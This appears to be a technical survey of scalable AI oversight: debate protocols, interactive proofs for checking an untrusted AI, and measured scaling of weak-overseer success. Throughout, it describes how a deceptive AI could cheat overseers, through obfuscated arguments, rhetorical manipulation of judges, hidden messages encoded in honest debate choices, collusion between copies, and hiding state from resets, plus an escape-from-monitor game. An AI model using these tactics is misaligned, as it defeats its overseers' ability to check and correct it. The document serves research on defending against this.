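An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability, even when the prover has unlimited computing power. An interactive argument is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call these two guarantees statistical and computational soundness. An argument again relies on the cryptographer's limit on the adversary, and it usually assumes that some problem is hard,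 so an AI that found a shortcut for that problem could cheat.

IP is the class of problems whose answers a polynomial-time verifier can check through an interactive proof. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a turn-limited game of Go. A verifier who could never finish such a computation can still check the answer, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as the prover becomes more capable.

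The theorem covers only questions with an exact mathematical definition. Whether a contract is fair depends on human judgement, which theorists model as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings are hidden. Shamir's proof rewrites the computation as polynomials, which can't be done to a black box. Chen and colleagues explain that IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle, but the corresponding result for two competing provers does. Protocols with a single prover need extra conditions.

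### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs to play a zero-sum game. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information.

One of their examples is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess that last statement, without having to think of the passport problem or its solution. The debate also follows a single line of argument and leaves out everything else one could say about Alaska and Bali.

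The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question for each setting, but they support it with a result from complexity theory. Replace the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, and let both debaters play perfectly. The questions the judge can then decide depend on how long the debate is:

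| What the judge hears | Class of questions | What the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | P | Questions it can answer alone |
| One statement by Alice | NP | Whether Alice has a solution that checks out |
| A statement and a reply | Σ₂P | Whether Alice has a statement that no reply defeats |
| Polynomially many turns | PSPACE | Whether Alice can win a long game |

### Finding one false step in a million

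A debate can settle a dispute about a long computation by repeatedly cutting the computation in half. For example, a small computation starts at 1, and each step doubles the number and subtracts 11 if the result is 11 or more. The first eight steps give 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7 and 3. Alice falsely claims that the eighth value is 6, and Bob disagrees.

1. Alice says the value after four steps is 5. Bob agrees, so the error must be in steps 5 to 8.
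2. Alice says the value after six steps is 7. Bob has 9, so he picks steps 5 and 6.
3. Alice says the value after five steps is 10. Bob agrees, which leaves only step 6.
4. The judge doubles 10, subtracts 11 and gets 9, which isn't the 7 that Alice gave. Alice loses.

Alice would have lost with any other lie too. The disputed stretch always starts at a value both sides accept and ends at one Bob knows is wrong, so it must contain a false step. If Alice had been honest and Bob had lied, the last step would have been correct and Bob would have lost.

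A computation of 2^20 steps, about a million, works the same way. The first round leaves 524,288 disputed steps, the second leaves 262,144, and the twentieth leaves one. A judge who checked one step a second would need 12 days to check them all. For 2^40 steps, the same judge would need 35,000 years, but a debate would take only 40 rounds. Each extra round doubles the computation the judge can oversee, much as each extra bit of key doubles an attacker's work.

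The method works only if the computation involves no chance. Suppose each step includes a coin flip and Alice reports 20 heads in a row. Each flip is plausible on its own, so Bob has no false step to point to, although the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million.

### An honest debater with limited power

The PSPACE result requires perfect play from the honest side too. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many primes there are below 2^n. Alice states the total and how many are in the lower half, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left for the judge to test. For n = 256, the judge does easy arithmetic for about 256 rounds. But the best counting method the paper cites takes about 2^(n/2) steps, here 2^128, as many as an attacker needs to search for a 128-bit key. If Bob can't do that computation, he doesn't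 know which half is wrong and can't refute a false total.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to win using polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest one that can use exponentially many. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In the simplest version, one debater, Alice, writes out all T steps of the computation, the other, Bob, points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

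Correct steps can't lead to a wrong result, so a lying Alice must write at least one false step, however capable she is. Bob can find it by redoing the T steps himself. If Alice is honest, even an all-powerful Bob has no false step to point to. The honest side needs on the order of T log T steps, which is about 21 million for T = 2^20. A person is asked the same number of questions however large T is.

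The judge also reads very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge reads when a computation is laid out as a circuit of logic gates. With 2^20 gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob disputes and three more for the gate's two inputs and its output. The paper also proves that, with all-powerful debaters, the judge needs to read at most on the order of log n bits for any problem that an efficient debate can solve, where n is the size of the input. These counts cover only reading, and a single bit could still represent a question that is hard to judge.

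People don't always give the same answer to such questions, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to allow for this. In their example, an AI reviews studies on whether caffeine improves learning. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her prediction. Whenever the computation needs a random choice, Alice and Bob each supply a random number and add the two, so neither can control the outcome alone.

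This version needs a limit on how strongly the final answer depends on individual judgements. If the probabilities of the human answers shift by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K × δ, for some constant K. Suppose a plan passes only if 100 separate checks all pass. Lowering each check's chance of passing from 100% to 99% lowers the plan's chance from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 63. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of T.

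The theorem guarantees that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, but not that the number is small. With K = 1, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one dispute. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a better analysis might reduce the number.

The guarantee rests on three further assumptions. A person must be able to check each step of the written argument, even if nobody has time to read all of it. The debaters must be able to predict human judgements very accurately. And each side must be able to question copies of the other that can't communicate, a technique called cross-examination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is systematically wrong about some questions.

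Under these assumptions, the dishonest AI needs no limit. The honest AI, however, must be able to write out or check the whole argument in steps a person could follow. An AI may reach a conclusion quickly through patterns it learned from data, while the human-readable argument for it could be far too long to write.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In recursive debate, the debaters don't write out the whole argument. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob chooses one to dispute, and she splits that one in turn. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this, and they called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

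*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with RSA. Alice claims that a large number N is prime, but it is the product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that N isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor of N. Bob knows that one of these two claims is false, but he would have to factor N to find out which, and no published method can do that in practice for a 2,048-bit number.

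Alice's strategy takes almost no computing, so lying is easier here than refuting the lie. If Bob guesses a range in each of 1,000 rounds, his chance of reaching the secret factor is 1 in 2^1000. Halving the argument helps Alice rather than the judge unless Bob knows where the error is.

In this example, a judge could get the right answer by letting Bob present the test instead of attacking Alice's argument. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier experiments with debate, and Bob won't always have a short proof of his own. Random checks don't help much. If a million-step argument contains one false step, checking 1,000 steps at random finds it about 0.1% of the time. An honest argument of the same length would look nearly the same to the judge.

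### Paying debaters for accurate doubt

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to find an error in Bob's estimates by picking a subclaim and saying whether his probability is too high or too low. Her payoff depends on the size of the error and on whether she named the right direction.

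Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so every subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a person then judged that subclaim, Alice would gain 0.1 with probability 0.9 and lose 0.9 with probability 0.1, for an average gain of zero. If Alice were instead honest and knew that all ten were true, she would gain 0.1 every time.

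In the full protocol, Alice splits the chosen subclaim again, and the debate continues until a person judges one of the final subclaims. The payments also depend on whether Bob's probabilities in one round are consistent with those in the round before. The payments grow each round, so an honest Alice recovers her earlier losses when Bob finally has to give an accurate probability.

Bob's new role creates a problem for honest provers. If a true conclusion needs all ten subclaims, Bob can reject it by saying that exactly one is false and giving each a 10% chance of being that one. Alice earns little by correcting such a small doubt. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if her argument is stable, meaning that for some number ρ, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

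An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, the worst possible value for that many subclaims. A conclusion drawn from the majority of studies is more stable. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so Bob would have to doubt each by 25% on average to reject the conclusion, which gives ρ = 4.

Stability also determines how much training the debaters need. With d rounds, training gets a useful signal about once in every ρ^d debates. For arguments that split into ten parts four times, that is once in 10,000 debates if ρ is 10, which is no better than choosing subclaims at random. If ρ is 4, it is once in 256. Splitting a long computation in half, as in the million-step example, again gives the worst value of ρ, because both halves have to be right.

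The protocol rejects honest arguments that are unstable. This makes the method less useful, but a dishonest prover gains nothing by violating the stability condition. An early version of the paper defined this condition incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

The theorem limits the computation of Bob, the estimator, relative to that of Alice, the prover. For every prover, there is an estimator that performs well on average over many questions and uses a limited number of gates, each of which may call a model as capable as the prover. If developers train both sides from the same model, this limit can still hold as the model improves. Similarly, in Bitcoin, a speedup that everyone shares doesn't change the attacker's share of the computing power.

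But the estimator still needs more computation than the prover. The proof's bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and 2^180 for 60, the number in the drug example if Alice presented all the studies at once. This is an upper bound, so a much smaller estimator might work as well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a practical one for this many subclaims.

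The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one using the true answers, which nobody could compute in a reasonable time, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. And because the guarantee holds only on average, the prover could still deceive the judge on a rare question.

### Persuasion and hidden messages

All these protocols depend on someone making the right final judgement. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily rhetoric sways people. Language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in short detective stories with known solutions. In some versions, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case to influence the reader, while the facts of the story stayed the same.

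Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rhetoric moved verdicts toward the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of rhetoric in a typical debate, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's statements unchanged. In a full debate, the opponent could point out the manipulation, which might reduce its effect. But an AI trained against human judges could find more effective techniques than the four in the study.

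Debate can be risky even when the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly and still pursue another goal through its choice of what to say. Suppose an AI could win each debate in a series with any of eight correct arguments. Each choice could carry three bits, so 86 debates would be enough to pass a 256-bit key to someone who knew the code.

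Their mathematical example uses doubly-efficient debate, where the judge tolerates small errors in the probabilities that Alice reports. With K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600. Alice can shift her reports slightly in one direction without losing, and the information she passes on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking groups of rounds for persistent shifts, which reduces how much information she can pass on but gives the judge more work.

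Debate also can't keep confidential data private in general. If both debaters see an employee's medical records, the dishonest one can show them to the judge. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that giving the data only to the honest debater still fails for some computations, even if everyone follows the rules.

### Where limits on the AI return

Irving and colleagues say that the two debaters must be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other can't refute. Training both from one model meets this requirement, but it doesn't ensure that either is honest. Chen and colleagues object to the assumption that one side will tell the truth. In theory, competition gives each debater a reason to be honest, since its opponent can win by exposing its lies. But two copies of a deceptive model might cooperate against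 the judge.

Irving and colleagues also consider an AI that could talk a person into something dangerous. They propose keeping statements short, because they think one short sentence is unlikely to persuade the person and Bob could point out the attempt before the next one. They are in effect assuming an absolute bound on how persuasive an AI can be in one sentence. Arbital argues that a far superhuman AI could manipulate anyone who reads its output, which casts doubt on that bound.

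Researchers have also tried to work out everything a developer would need to show before relying on debate. The developer would present this in a safety case, a document that gives the reasoning and evidence for believing a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research. The AI works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and returns a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

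The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well.
2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers almost all the time.
3. The AI stays about as accurate while in use, because debate training continues.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim requires evidence that the AI isn't holding back good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues call such evidence an exploration guarantee and say nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. The second claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, which for prover-estimator debate means the important questions must have stable arguments. It also requires human judgements without large systematic errors, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts.

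The fourth claim limits the setting to low-stakes work. If the AI made 1,000 decisions between updates and got 1% of them wrong, the developer would have to show that ten bad decisions couldn't cause a disaster, even if the AI had coordinated them. The sketch also requires the final paper to pass every one of several repeated debates. Since the same model would check the paper each time, the errors might not be independent, and more repetitions might add little.

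Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. In their sketch, the estimator gets a polynomial factor more computing than the prover, which is a relative bound. They also assume that the AI is not "extremely superhuman" when they argue that it could do little damage from inside the datacentre and when they rule out that it could manipulate its own training. That is an absolute bound, but they give no number for it, so a developer with a more capable model would need other evidence that the argument still applies.

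## Checking a single untrusted AI with interactive proofs

Debate needs an honest side, and two copies of a deceptive model may not provide one. Interactive proofs already let a weak overseer check a single powerful AI without an opponent, provided the question has an exact mathematical definition. Most work that people want from AI also depends on facts or judgments from outside the computation. Whether the overseer can check that work depends on how much one false fact can change the result.

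### Computations that consult the world

A computation is oracle-aided if some of its steps query an oracle and use the answer. The oracle could be a person's judgment, a laboratory experiment or the web. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an AI writes a long legal contract, and the computation that checks it queries a human expert about every passage.

Shamir's method and other standard proof systems rely on algebra, so they can't handle such steps. A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for any oracle. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

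### Why no brief check covers every task

Suppose an AI claims that a contract of 10,000 passages contains no unfair clause, when it contains one. The AI's record of the review needs only one false answer. An overseer who asks the lawyer about 100 passages at random has a 1% chance of finding the false answer.

In general, no cleverer protocol does much better. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for some computations, the number of questions the overseer asks must grow in proportion to the length of the whole computation. In the proof, a cheating AI runs the honest program but changes the oracle's answer to one random question. It then sends exactly the messages an honest AI would send if the changed answer were true. The overseer can detect the change only by asking the oracle that question, and the messages don't reveal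 which question it is.

This cheating AI does no more computing than an honest one, so limiting the AI to polynomial time doesn't help. The theorem therefore covers interactive arguments as well as proofs. In a debate, the opponent would point to the false answer.

Some claims are easy to check with the help of a secret, and the same paper proves a limit on how short a proof of such a claim can be. Chiesa and colleagues illustrate the computation behind this result with a table of 2^m rows, each containing m random bits. The AI claims that some row is all zeros. If m is 20, the table has about a million rows, and there is a 37% chance that none is all zeros. If such a row exists, the secret is its 20-bit label. An AI that has this label can send it to the overseer, who checks the claim by reading the row's 20 bits. Barbara and colleagues proved that the AI's messages can't be much shorter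 than the label. For ordinary computations without an oracle, far shorter proofs exist.

Chiesa and colleagues use the table to prove a different result, about privacy. They let the overseer work as long as the computation itself, or much longer, and ask whether the AI can prove its claim without revealing the label. Suppose the table has no all-zero row. A cheating AI picks a row at random, pretends that it is all zeros and runs the honest program. Unless the overseer reads that row, it sees what it would see if the claim were true. A reliable overseer must therefore read the row, which requires knowing its label. In their example from drug discovery, the label is the secret structure of a molecule and the columns are laboratory tests.

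Both results show that no method works for every oracle. They rely on oracles with random answers, but real tasks may have more structure that an overseer can use.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a wrong answer can change which questions come next, and an answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked.

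Suppose an AI grades 10,000 medical images as a particular radiologist would, runs a billion-step statistical analysis on the grades, and reports that a treatment works. Suppose also that any 1,000 of the grades could be wrong without changing the conclusion, so ε is 0.1. The simplest protocol has four steps:

1. The AI lists all 10,000 images and grades and sends the overseer a short fingerprint of the list. It computes the fingerprint with a hash tree, which lets it later reveal any single entry and prove that the entry was on the list.
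2. The AI proves that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the reported conclusion. The grades are now ordinary data, so this step involves no oracle and an existing interactive argument is enough.
3. The overseer picks 2/ε entries at random, here 20. The AI reveals them, and the overseer asks the radiologist to grade those 20 images.
4. The overseer accepts if the proof is valid and all 20 grades match.

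If the conclusion is false, more than 1,000 grades on the list must be wrong. The chance that 20 random checks miss all of them is about 12%. With 264 checks, the chance is less than one in 2^40. A list of ten million grades with the same ε would need no more checks.

The number of checks is a true security parameter. The overseer draws the sample after the AI has committed to its list, so greater intelligence doesn't help the AI avoid it. The AI's computing power matters only for the fingerprint and the proof. An AI that found two lists with the same fingerprint could wait for the sample and then reveal whichever entries looked better. With a 256-bit hash, finding two such lists should take about 2^128 operations unless the AI finds a shortcut, and the overseer can use a longer hash with little extra computation.

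Chen and colleagues also give a version without hashing that is sound even if the AI has unlimited computing power, but it requires more work from the overseer. With hashing, the overseer's running time depends mainly on 1/ε and the length of the input. Without it, the running time also grows with the product of ε, the number of oracle questions and the circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. With 10,000 questions, an ε of 0.1 and a depth of 1,000, that product is a million.

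### Oracles with algebraic structure

Robustness is unnecessary if the oracle is low-degree, meaning its answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial over a large finite number system. Two different polynomials of degree at most k agree at no more than k points. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once.

The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. A single false answer changes the second polynomial at almost every point. The overseer picks one random point, gets the value of both polynomials there, and asks the oracle one question to check that the values are consistent. If the degree is 2^30 and the number system has 2^128 elements, a false answer goes undetected with probability at most 2^-98.

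This protocol is sound only against an AI with limited computing power, since the commitments rely on the hardness of a lattice problem. The oracle must also answer at the random point, which usually corresponds to no real question, so a human judge can't serve as the oracle. Anyone can extend a database into a low-degree polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, and the overseer has to trust whoever computes it.

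### Resetting the AI between questions

The fingerprint stops the AI from changing its list after it learns which entries the overseer will check. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, do this without cryptography by using the developer's control over the machine. The overseer saves the AI's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. Each reply depends only on the saved state and one question, so the replies together amount to a fixed list.

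This method is sound against an AI with unlimited computing power. After the overseer reads the description of the computation once, its remaining work depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Guan and colleagues doubt that relying on cryptographic assumptions is prudent for AI oversight. They point to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and to a preprint that relies on the new results to propose a subexponential algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

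The method needs a limit on the AI's memory rather than on its computing power. The guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the reset doesn't erase. A developer can disconnect the machine from storage and networks, but a more capable AI might find somewhere the developer overlooked.

Rewinding also reduces the security level the overseer needs. Guan and colleagues compared this approach with Flock, a conventional system for proving that a large batch of hash computations is correct. A cheating prover can make attempts against Flock in private until one works, so Flock is designed for 128 bits of security. With rewinding, every attempt takes place in front of the overseer, so a one in 2^40 chance of success per attempt is low enough. The lower security target and the absence of hashing made the prover about twice as fast as Flock's.

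Chen and colleagues had left experiments to future work, and Guan and colleagues ran a small one. Their oracle was a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and is right 59% of the time. The computation ran this program on up to 67 million different sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on a proposed digit. The overseer checked only 74 to 80 of the guesses, however many there were, with a chance of error below one in 2^40. At the largest size, the overseer took about an eighth as long as running the whole vote, and the prover took about 60 times as long as the vote.

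The experiment measured how much work the protocol takes with honest provers and doesn't show that the method is useful for real oversight. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the vote was robust. They point out that an overseer could estimate a simple majority by sampling about 80 guesses, without any prover. The protocol is worth using only when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, as the medical example does.

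### Signed answers

An oracle can instead sign its answers. A laboratory could digitally sign each test result, and a physician could sign each judgment. Each signature would cover both the question and the answer, so that the AI can't reuse the answer for a different question. The AI then uses an ordinary argument to prove that it has a record in which every signature is valid and the computation reaches the reported conclusion, so the overseer doesn't need to query the oracle.

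Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every oracle-aided computation, including the contract review, where one false answer matters. The AI would have to forge a signature to change that answer. It can also keep the record secret, so a drug company could prove that its molecule passed the tests without revealing the molecule's structure.

The overseer has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the signing key. The signatures and the proof are also secure only against an AI with limited computing power. An AI might find a better attack on the signature scheme, as Mythos Preview did on HAWK.

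Signing doesn't reduce the oracle's work, because the oracle can sign only answers it has given. The lawyer would have to judge all 10,000 passages. In the robust protocol, the AI can instead fill in its own predictions of the radiologist's grades, and the radiologist grades only the sampled images. Signatures therefore work better when the oracle is a database or laboratory test than when it is a person with limited time.

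### Proofs that grow with the work

An AI agent may work on a task for weeks and receive new information as it works. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) constructs short proofs that the AI updates after each step, without keeping or repeating the earlier work. These proofs are sound against an AI with limited computing power, assuming that Learning with Errors, a lattice problem, is hard.

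With signed answers, anyone can check such a proof without asking the oracle anything. For robust computations without signatures, the overseer needs a secret key so that the AI can't tell which answers the overseer will check. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that, even for a simple majority vote, some secrecy or randomness is necessary if the overseer asks few questions and the public setup information is short. If the AI can predict which answers the overseer will check, it can make those correct and falsify others.

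Robustness is also harder to achieve at every step than at the end. A final verdict based on 10,000 answers may still be correct when 1,000 of them are wrong, but the AI's notes halfway through may record each answer separately, so one false answer makes the notes wrong. The guarantee covers an intermediate state only if it would take many false answers to make that state wrong.

The table compares the methods, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of rounds of questions that depend on earlier answers, and λ is the security parameter.

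| Method | What the overseer must assume | Questions to the oracle | Sound against unlimited computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint and sample (Chen and colleagues) | ε-robust computation | 1/ε | No |
| Version without hashing (Chen and colleagues) | ε-robust computation | d/ε | Yes |
| Low-degree oracle (Chen and colleagues) | Answers follow a low-degree polynomial | 1 | No |
| Rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | ε-robust computation, no memory that survives a reset | 1/ε | Yes |
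| Signed answers (Chiesa and colleagues) | Trustworthy signer | 0 | No |
| Updatable proof with a secret key (Goldwasser and Kalai) | Robustness at each state the overseer checks | λ/ε | No |

### The overseer must know the procedure

All these protocols show that the AI carried out a particular computation correctly, and the overseer has to specify that computation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their methods, which don't cover tasks that people don't know how to do. Those tasks are one of the main reasons for wanting scalable oversight.

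The overseer can describe a test of the work instead of the work itself. For example, the overseer can list the laboratory tests that a drug molecule should pass without knowing how an AI found it. But for many other tasks, no adequate test exists. Nobody has a procedure that finds every backdoor in a large program, so a proof that the AI's code passed a list of checks doesn't rule out backdoors that those checks miss. The AI could propose a better procedure, but the overseer would have to judge whether that procedure is sound.

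### Is human judgment robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn isn't very meaningful. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The assumption fits conclusions that rest on a large body of evidence. In the earlier example, 40 of 60 drug studies agree, and they would still be a majority after any nine errors, so ε is 0.15 and 2/ε is about 14 checks. If 4,000 of 6,000 studies agreed, 14 checks would still be enough.

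The protocol is poorly suited to finding a single flaw. In the contract with one unfair clause, changing one answer in 10,000 reverses the conclusion, so ε is below 1/10,000 and the protocol would need more than 20,000 checks. Asking five people about each passage doesn't help. The AI then has to falsify three of the five answers about one passage, out of 50,000 answers in total, so ε is 1/25,000 and the overseer needs 50,000 checks. Redundancy protects against scattered mistakes, but an adversary can concentrate its lies on one passage. The same problem arises when reviewing code for a backdoor.

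People are also inconsistent, while the protocols assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose the radiologist gives a different grade 5% of the time when shown an image again. An honest AI that reported the first grades would pass 20 checks only 36% of the time, and 264 checks about once in a million attempts. The overseer could allow some mismatches, but would then need more checks to tell an honest AI from a cheating one.

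Finally, the protocols check only that the AI's record matches what people say, which may be wrong. An AI that writes a contract can word an unfair clause so that the lawyer approves it. The record then correctly reports the lawyer's approval, so the overseer accepts it no matter how many answers the overseer checks. Having the lawyer sign the answers doesn't help either, because the lawyer would sign the mistaken approval.

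## Oversight games between stronger and weaker models

Interactive proofs don't cover work that nobody can specify as a procedure. For such work, researchers have measured how often a weaker model catches a stronger one that is trying to deceive it. The results give a first estimate of how fast oversight fails as the capability gap between the models grows.

### Four games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models play four games against each other. Each game had an overseer, called the Guard, and an adversary, called Houdini. Nearly every model played both roles in every game.

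- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the overseers.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question. The overseer is the judge, who can't see the text that the question is about.
- In Backdoor Code, the adversary adds a hidden flaw to a working program, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one.
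- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from a monitor. A third model narrates the events and decides who won.

Engels and colleagues summarised the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_O and the adversary's is E_A, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400)).

An overseer and adversary with equal ratings each win half their games. An overseer rated 400 points below the adversary wins about 9% of games, and one rated 800 points below wins about 1%. The overseer's odds of winning halve with every 120 points it falls behind.

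Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, choosing the ratings that best fit the observed win rates. They measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' answers.

### From general ability to skill at a game

Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three phases. Below some level g₁, a player can't play at all, like a toddler at a chessboard. Above a higher level g₂, nobody can play any better, as with two adults playing noughts and crosses. In between, skill rises in a straight line. If g is the general rating, the rating in the game is

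- E₁ if g is at most g₁,
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂,
- E₂ if g is at least g₂.

The slope α is the number of points a player gains in the game for each point of general ability. The first test of the curve used a counting game in which players take turns saying one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. All three phases of the curve appeared. The weakest models often broke the rules, and the strongest played perfectly.

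The oversight games mostly showed the middle phase, with different slopes for the overseer and the adversary. The table's last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the adversary's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Adversary's rating as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
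| Debate | Rises | Stays about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the adversary's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Starts higher but rises more slowly | Starts lower but rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises faster than the adversary's | Rises | 9.4% |

Debate's figure of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The figures for the other games are much lower, but random play almost never wins those games.

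The overseer does badly in Mafia and Wargames even though its skill rises faster with general ability than the adversary's does. Its steeper slope helps when both models improve together, but a wide gap in general ability still hurts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the overseer's slope is 1.2 and the adversary's is 0.8. If both models gain 100 points of general ability, the overseer gains 120 points in the game and the adversary gains 80, so oversight improves. If only the adversary gains 100 points, the overseer falls 80 points further behind.

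In Backdoor Code, oversight gets worse as both models become more capable, even if the capability gap between them stays the same. More capable adversaries wrote working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection. The adversary's gains therefore reflect programming ability more than stealth. They could level off once models can nearly always write a working backdoor, so this cause of worsening oversight may be temporary.

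### Using each checked model to oversee the next

An overseer facing a much stronger model could try to close the gap in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Christiano's iterated amplification also works in stages. Engels and colleagues assume that every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' success probabilities to get the overall probability of success.

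Their equations are easiest to follow when both slopes are 1. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let h be the overseer's head start, meaning its advantage in the game over an adversary of equal general ability. With n equal steps, each adversary is D/n points more capable than its overseer, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

(1 + 10^((D/n − h)/400))^(−n).

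Take a general gap of 800 points and a head start of 400:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 50 | 88% | 13% |

Splitting the capability gap into smaller steps helps at first because each step is easier to oversee. But an adversary no more capable than its overseer still wins one game in 11 here, so no step can succeed more than 91% of the time. Beyond four steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps, and going from four steps to eight raises the chance of failure from 67% to 73%. Adding steps therefore differs from adding bits to a key, which always makes the attacker's search longer.

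The head start matters much more than the number of steps. With the same gap of 800 points and the best number of steps, the success rate is 88% with a head start of 800 points and about 99% with 1,200. With no head start, a single step is best and succeeds 1% of the time.

If the head start is large, nested oversight makes the risk of failure grow much more slowly as the gap widens. In a single step, every 400 points added to the gap multiply the odds of failure by ten, whereas in a chain with the best number of steps, doubling the gap only about doubles the chance of failure, as long as that chance is small. With a head start of 1,600 points, such a chain fails about 0.13% of the time for a gap of 800 points and 1.2% for a gap of 8,000.

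Few of the measured games offer anything like this. Engels and colleagues compare their results with a US safety goal for nuclear reactors, that core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years. In the example, the overseer would need a head start of about 2,040 points to reduce the failure rate of one chain to one in 10,000. The general ratings of all 14 models spanned only 274 points.

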